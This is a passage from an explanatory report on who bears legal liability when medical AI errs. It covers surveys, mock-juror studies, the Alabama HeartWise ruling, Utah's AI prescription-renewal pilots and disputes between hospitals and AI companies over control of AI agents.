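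Majorities of both physicians and the public would hold the physician liable, but physicians were more willing to hold companies and hospitals liable too. Physicians' answers may partly reflect self-interest, though they also know more about who chooses and configures the software. Their views did not vary by specialty. Younger members of the public were more likely to hold nearly every party liable, which suggests that people can blame a company without excusing the doctor.

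*Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey of radiologists, in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for a bad outcome involving AI and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Because the first answer is a prediction and the second a preference, a radiologist could hold both views without contradiction.

In surveys of students, answers about who is to blame for AI errors depend on whom researchers ask and how. At least half of the university students in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* agreed that a doctor who uses AI is responsible for the resulting errors. In *Medical students and house officers’ perception, attitude and potential barriers*, a survey of 1,346 medical students and junior doctors in Egypt, 55.3% said the company that created the AI would be liable.

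Estimates of how many clinicians worry about accountability for an AI's misdiagnosis vary just as widely. *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* combined four studies in which between 12% and 85% of respondents raised this concern. The pooled estimate was 38%, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 73%, which is too wide to be of much use.

Some doctors in two studies feared blame both for following AI and for departing from it. In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of British general practitioners, one doctor expected to be sued for not ordering "a million tests that ChatGPT suggested", and another thought that lawyers would use AI output against doctors and so encourage defensive medicine. One doctor interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected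 that a psychiatrist who trusted a machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide. Others worried about the legal risk when their own assessment did not match the AI's recommendation.

### Why blame moves towards the physician

Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and a co-author noted in *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2025 that people consistently regard physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Their explanation was that people see the physician as controlling how the AI is used, so responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator" (quoted in Bettelheim).

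In their view, society expects physicians to rely on AI to reduce errors but also to know exactly when to override it. Myers calls this an "almost superhuman" burden in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025). Patil adds, in McCombs School of Business' *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?* (2025), that physicians have to interpret technology that even its creators cannot fully explain, and that the resulting hesitation threatens patient care. The article is an argument, not an experiment, so its predictions about burnout and further errors still need testing.

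Its explanation nevertheless shows a weakness in using blame as evidence of control. People blame the person who seems to be in control, and a signed report can make a hurried radiologist seem to be in control even when she is a "liability sink", someone held liable for the AI's errors despite having little control over them.

### What lawyers and the public add

Lawyers look for facts that the mock jurors never received. In *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), two American lawyers helped design the study and eight others wrote legal memos about invented cases involving medical AI. In one case, a doctor used a translation tool that sent private health information to an outside company. The eight lawyers had to assess the patient's claims, the doctor's defence and what the doctor should have done beforehand.

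One of the lawyers' first questions was whether the hospital required the doctor to use the tool. If it did, they expected less diligence from her. A doctor who chose the tool herself would have to do more to understand how it worked and prevent harm, and an injured patient might be more likely to sue her. The American Medical Association similarly holds that whoever requires a tool should bear the liability for it. The distinction would also help the radiologist in the CT case, since the hospital bought the tool. But the memos came from only eight lawyers, who were identifying possible risks, not predicting how often each claim would succeed.

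British studies suggest that people want a professional to remain responsible but do not expect that person to prevent every harm alone. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* (Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports on workshops with 31 experts, including developers, pathologists and patient representatives, about an AI system that analyses oesophageal cells. Participants discussed how professionals could retain ultimate responsibility so that patients would trust the process. Some warned against keeping a human in the loop everywhere, because an overloaded health service can also harm patients by refusing to automate.

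The pathologists in those workshops distinguished an error, which falls below the expected standard, from a discrepancy, which is an ordinary difference of opinion between experts. They assumed that only errors would create liability, but it is uncertain how a court would treat a disagreement between a pathologist and an AI. Judging by the radiology experiments, many lay people seem to treat a discrepancy with the AI as evidence of an error, at least when the AI turns out to be right.

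Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, interviewed or surveyed 20 people in the United Kingdom, 17 of whom identified with a minority or marginalised group. Participants saw responsibility for dealing with the harms of medical AI as shared, but placed it mainly with regulators. This is compatible with the American public's readiness to hold physicians liable, because who should prevent harm across the health system is a separate question from who should answer after a particular patient has been injured.

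### What the penalty does to independent judgement

If jurors punish a radiologist more for wrongly disagreeing with the AI than for wrongly agreeing with it, accountability gives her a reason to defer to the AI, even though it is supposed to make her think for herself.

The model by Wei and colleagues can be used to estimate roughly how large that incentive is. In it, a doctor compares the liability from agreeing with an AI with the liability from disagreeing. In the bleed case, 50.0% of participants sided against the radiologist who wrongly agreed and 72.9% against the one who wrongly disagreed. If a doctor's liability is proportional to these figures, always agreeing carries less liability than always disagreeing whenever the AI is right more than about 41% of the time. Disclosing the error rates reduces the figures to 34.0% and 48.8% but leaves the threshold at about 41%, so jurors would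 be more lenient but agreeing would keep its advantage.

The pressure depends on what the AI has found. Suppose the CT tool clears a scan but the radiologist suspects a bleed. Judging by the experiments, she has no legal reason to keep quiet, because the tool's mistake would not excuse her if she missed the bleed. But if the tool flags a patch that she considers harmless, she can protect herself by ordering another scan. The penalty therefore discourages her mainly from dismissing alerts. Bernstein worries that this will lead to defensive medicine, with more follow-up scans, higher costs and more anxious patients.

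Some of that caution would be welcome. In the case of the overruled alert, another scan would probably have revealed the bleed, and a correct warning should make a radiologist look harder. In the example with 360 alerts, checking every one would mean 180 unnecessary follow-ups a year to avoid dismissing any of the 180 real bleeds. Many patients would accept that for a dangerous bleed, but they might not for a tool that flags minor abnormalities and leads to biopsies.

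No study has yet shown that fear of this penalty changes how radiologists work. The nearest evidence is the earlier experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, which had only six radiologists. They followed false alarms somewhat more often when the AI's result would stay on file. Baird believes the incentive is real, because a radiologist who wrongly disagrees with the AI can expect the other side to use the disagreement against her.

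A hospital could reduce the penalty by having radiologists read each scan before and after seeing the AI's result, and by measuring the tool's error rates on its own patients so that a court could hear them. Both could also improve judgement, but the first takes time that a busy department may not have. If the hospital required two readings without shortening the queue, a radiologist might record both after barely looking at the scan. Unless the patient's lawyer obtained the reading times, jurors would hear only that she had read it twice and would credit her with care she had not taken.

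## What court cases, insurers and autonomous systems in use show

In a 2024 review, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha found only 51 American court decisions about physical injuries involving software, including both AI and ordinary programs. According to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Mello said in June 2026 that courts had not worked out whether an AI company answers for mistakes as a doctor does, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". She saw little evidence that many such claims were coming.

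The small number of rulings may understate the number of injuries, because patients may not know that AI played a part in their care, and parties who settle often agree to keep the terms secret. If the patient with the missed bleed settled, the public might never learn whether the developer, the hospital or an insurer had paid. Insurers' claims files would be better evidence, but they are private.

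Speaking about AI in general, Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that American courts are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. In the best-known medical case, the patient's family lost its negligence claim against the software company, but not its whole case.

### The Alabama heart-screening case

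The Alabama Supreme Court decided *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* on 26 May 2023. The case concerned Joshua Sampson, a 29-year-old man whose father had died of a congenital heart defect. The family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. In August 2015 Sampson went to a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, which used a screening program licensed from HeartWise, a Texas company. The clinic's staff gave patients up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into its software. The software marked each result as normal or abnormal and produced a report for the doctor and the patient.

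Sampson's report listed the ultrasound of his left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, as within the normal range. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner in effect told him he was healthy at a follow-up visit in September. He collapsed and died on 5 October. The autopsy found an irregular heartbeat caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital heart condition.

His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and the two doctors who owned it. She alleged negligence, and also fraud, because HeartWise's advertising had promised a comprehensive check. The trial court ruled for all the defendants without a trial. The Supreme Court upheld only part of that ruling.

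| Claim | Result in 2023 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by HeartWise | Failed | She had no evidence that HeartWise had carried out any of its own duties carelessly. |
| Fraud by HeartWise | Revived | A jury could find that its website helped persuade Joshua Sampson to go. |
| Negligence by the clinic and its doctors | Revived | They had never asked the trial court to rule on this claim. |
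| Fraud by the clinic | Failed | He had already made his appointment before he saw the advertising in the waiting room. |

The developer, HeartWise, won partly because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, which is the reason Bettelheim's article gives. Clause 2.4 gave the clinic "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The court also used the agreement to establish what HeartWise had undertaken to do, which was to supply the software, enter the data correctly and return the report. The doctors had to interpret the tests and diagnose the patient.

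The negligence claim also failed because of how Alicia Sampson framed it. She accused HeartWise of misreading the tests and missing the diagnosis, but not of entering wrong numbers or using inaccurate protocols. On appeal she argued that the program was badly designed, but her complaint had not alleged this. Her own cardiology expert blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a program built for people in their fifties, and said he was not criticising HeartWise. Her allegations also concerned medical care, which Alabama regulates through a malpractice statute, and both sides agreed that the statute did not cover HeartWise.

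The judgment therefore gives developers less protection than the licence clause suggests. The court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for accurate data entry and accurate protocols. If the patient with the missed bleed could show that the CT tool's alarm threshold was wrong, she would have a stronger claim than Alicia Sampson's, even if the hospital had signed the same clause. A developer's advertising can also expose it to claims despite its contract with a clinic. One justice disagreed about the advertising, pointing out that Joshua Sampson had written on the clinic's form that he heard about it from his sister.

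The case is an imperfect precedent for clinical AI because the judgment describes software that applied set protocols rather than learning from data. But it shows how an accountable human in the loop can fail. The doctors could have ordered a full ultrasound or kept Sampson out of the program. HeartWise employed no independent doctor to review results. One of the clinic's doctors said that HeartWise did not receive the ultrasound images, and testified that nobody had interpreted them before Sampson died. The contract therefore gave the final decision to people who, on this evidence, had seen only the measurements, whereas the radiologist in the missed-bleed case had at least glanced at the scan.

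The 2023 judgment sent the surviving claims back to the trial court without ordering anyone to pay. The trial court would have to apply ordinary negligence and fraud law. Any award would consist of punitive damages, the only kind Alabama allows for wrongful death.

### Prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval

Utah has agreed to let software act before a doctor has seen the case, whereas in Alabama a doctor received the software's report before the patient acted on it. Utah's AI office can relax certain state rules for a company that tests a product under an agreement with the office. Its first agreement on prescriptions was with Doctronic, a company that offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has signatures from October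 2025, although its title calls it a draft, and the service began in January 2026.

Doctronic's AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness. The system checks a pharmacy database for a more recent prescription, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a doctor.

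*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are eligible for AI-driven renewal. They include the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, although Doctronic described routine refills as lower-risk. Wrongly renewing a blood thinner could seriously harm a patient who has started bleeding easily and needs a doctor to reconsider the drug.

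A newer pilot from Nolla Health lets AI issue first prescriptions. It covers creams and other topical treatments for acne in adults, but not severe acne or oral medicines. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system chooses from preapproved treatments using facial images and structured clinical data. Both pilots reduce human review in stages.

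| Human review | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each one beforehand | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor checks each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | 500 patients, with daily checks |
| A doctor checks a sample afterwards | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | A weekly sample |

By contrast, Doctronic's co-founder told Fortune (2026) that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication. If they reviewed only 250 patients across all 192 drugs, they would have very little evidence about most of the drugs.

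From the second stage onwards, both systems are autonomous clinical AI. How well a later check protects patients depends on how quickly an error does harm. A day's delay seldom matters with an acne cream. Doctronic's contract sets no deadline for checks in its second stage, so a patient could take the wrong dose for some time before anyone noticed. If an autonomous CT reader made an error, a check the next morning might come too late to prevent brain damage.

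ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that Doctronic was still in the first stage, with doctors reviewing every refill, although the company expected to move to full automation soon. The original contract ran for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

The contract makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service. It preserves all of an injured patient's legal remedies and requires Doctronic to protect the state's AI office and licensing division against claims. But Utah did not create strict liability, so a patient harmed by a wrong renewal would still need grounds to sue under existing law.

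A doctor's name may still appear on the renewal. The licensing division has promised not to discipline a clinician who was only the named prescriber, provided that the clinician relied on the AI and did not deal directly with the patient or another provider. This is fair to the clinician, who made no decision about the case, but it leaves the patient with the name of someone who may never have considered whether the drug was still suitable. The patient could still try to sue the named prescriber, who could become a liability sink in court even though the licensing division regards them as having done nothing wrong.

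An injured patient would also need an explanation. In its proposal, which is part of the contract, Doctronic promises to log every decision point and keep the logs available for review. But the contract exempts the AI from a telehealth rule that requires providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients. The state might therefore learn more about a wrong renewal than the patient who took the drug.

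Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. The AI office and Doctronic can each end the test at any time and for any reason. Of these, pharmacists are best placed to stop an individual mistake, but only if the problem is visible from the prescription or the pharmacy's records.

ABC News quotes Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania as saying that, whatever people call it, Utah has given "something that is not human a medical license". Such a licence lets software do a doctor's task without making it a legal person that can own things or be sued. Utah bars AI personhood by statute, and the company signed the contract and would owe any damages. Idaho has a similar ban, and lawmakers there have also introduced legislation to license AI medical services.

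### Early results and the medical board's objections

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a status report on its web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where the AI and the supervising clinicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk to the patient as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

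Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. If the same rates held in the second stage and each of its 1,000 patients made one request, the AI would issue about 65 renewals that a doctor would not have approved. Some of these disagreements might be trivial, and the doctor might sometimes be wrong.

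These figures are less impressive than the 99.2% agreement with human clinicians that Fortune reported from Doctronic. The same percentage appears in the company's proposal, where it refers to treatment plans in a study of 500 urgent-care video and online consultations. In that study, the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases. Neither result measures how safely the system renews prescriptions.

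The reviewers in the pilot were Doctronic's own doctors. They may have known the drugs and the system well, but they were judging their employer's product. If they saw the AI's recommendation before forming their own view, automation bias could also have raised the agreement rate. The state has started an independent review.

In a letter dated 20 April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, told ABC News that he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from press reports of its launch. The five people who oversaw it were AI specialists, none of them doctors. Zach Boyd, the director of the AI office, had told the board that medical professionals rigorously reviewed the pilot before launch, according to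 KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*.

The American College of Physicians objected to letting AI approve renewals without a doctor reviewing each one and taking responsibility for it at the time. It argued that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition or a complication from the drug. This objection is stronger than one about clerical errors, because the AI could follow its questions correctly and still miss a problem that a doctor would have noticed in conversation. The college also warned that agreement between the AI and reviewing doctors did not by itself prove safety. But doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, as Doctronic's proposal points out, and a patient who cannot get a renewal may stop taking a necessary drug.

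The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused to suspend the pilot because a licensed physician was reviewing every refill in the first stage. That reason was reasonable in April but would no longer apply once the AI issued renewals by itself. The state invited the board to discuss Doctronic's monthly reports and said the state could change or cancel the pilot in response to them. The board can therefore contribute to the supervision but cannot stop the pilot itself.

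Utah's permission may also not be enough. The FDA oversees AI that directly affects medical decisions, and Doctronic's executives would not tell ABC News whether they had sought its permission. They regard the service as the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, raised the same problem about Nolla. She told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, so the FDA might have to approve the product first.

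### A malpractice policy for software

Doctronic carries a malpractice policy that covers the AI, and describes the policy as the first of its kind. The insurance is not compulsory, since Utah's contract requires the company to have the financial resources to run the service responsibly but does not require a policy or set a minimum amount of cover.

How much the policy would help a patient depends on its limit, its exclusions and whether cover continues when doctors stop approving each prescription renewal. The insurer could make continued human review a condition of cover, which would give it more practical influence over the pilot than the medical board has. But patients and pharmacists cannot normally read a private insurance contract, so they cannot tell whether it includes this condition.

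Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add optional exclusions for generative AI, drafted by the data company Verisk, to general liability policies. These policies often exclude professional medical services anyway, so the malpractice policy usually matters more to an injured patient. A hospital that uses the CT tool has to check whether its malpractice policy excludes AI, or covers it only when a radiologist reviews the scan.

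Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, sees Doctronic's insurance policy as a possible sign that more technology companies will accept a share of liability. One company's purchase is weak evidence for a trend. Doctronic also had a particular reason to buy insurance, because it needed patients, pharmacists and state officials to trust a service that would eventually run without a doctor's prior approval.

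### Autonomous eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina before the patient notices vision loss. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the retina and indicates whether the patient should see an eye specialist. A primary care clinic can use it without a specialist reading the images, so it is an example of autonomous clinical AI that predates the Utah pilots.

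Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, has proposed that the creator of an autonomous system should accept liability for harm when a clinic uses the system properly and for its approved purpose, and should hold malpractice insurance. The clinic would remain responsible for using and maintaining the device correctly. If the AI only assists a physician, the physician would remain fully liable. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* (Cestonaro, Delicati and colleagues, 2023) summarises the proposal in a review of 23 articles.

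Another article in the review, by Channa and colleagues, gives the main reason for treating autonomous systems differently. Primary care physicians lack an eye specialist's knowledge, so they should not be liable for a wrong result. A family doctor who signed the screening report could not tell whether the software had missed a damaged blood vessel. Holding her liable would not improve the diagnosis, but the developer can test and correct the software.

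This arrangement resembles strict liability combined with insurance, but relies on the developer's agreement instead of a statute. A published proposal does not bind a company in court. The contract a clinic signed determines what it can claim, and the words "used properly" leave room for dispute. If the software missed the disease in a blurred photograph, the developer might blame the clinic's camera or staff, and the clinic might reply that the software should have rejected the image. The clinic could stop using the system, but only the developer could correct a fault in the model.

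Under Abràmoff's rule, a radiologist advised by the CT tool would be fully liable for the missed bleed, however long her queue. Liability would shift abruptly to the developer once the same tool issued reports by itself. A developer might then prefer to keep a radiologist involved as protection against lawsuits, even if she had too little time to improve the results. The rule works better for eye screening because the clinician there is plainly not a second reader.

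### The dispute over hospital agents

An AI agent carries out a series of steps by itself, often by operating other software. In a hospital it might read a patient's record, order a test and send a message. Acting in several steps gives it more ways to cause harm than a tool that classifies one scan, and makes it harder to identify which decision a clinician should review.

Tanner (2026), in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, reports that Anderson described a "standoff" in October between many health systems and the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. They disagree about who will control AI agents and who will answer for them. Anderson said health care providers remain the liable party in most American states when something goes wrong while they are using AI. Hospitals are particularly worried that an agent could act outside their protected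 systems and expose patients' private information.

The account rests on Anderson's conference remarks and does not identify the hospitals or quote the contracts, so it is unclear how many negotiations have stalled or whether any company has offered to pay for its agent's mistakes. Anderson also said that Utah was considering shared liability, although the state's contract with Doctronic leaves the patient's remedies to existing law.

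Control is probably the harder issue to settle, because the hospital and the AI company share it. A hospital can limit the records an agent may open, require approval for certain orders and cut off its access. The company can change the model and may know more about how it fails. If the hospital must answer for everything but cannot test a new version before the company installs it, it answers for an agent it only partly controls. A company that must answer for everything may reasonably object that it cannot see how the hospital has configured the agent or whether anyone responds to its warnings.

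Companies may try to resolve the dispute by writing contracts for agents that, like HeartWise's licence in the Alabama case, leave final authority over patient care to the hospital's doctors. In Alabama, a doctor received the report and could act on it, so the clause at least matched a stage in the work. If an agent has already ordered the test or sent the message by the time a doctor hears of it, the same clause would give her final authority over a decision she had no chance to make.
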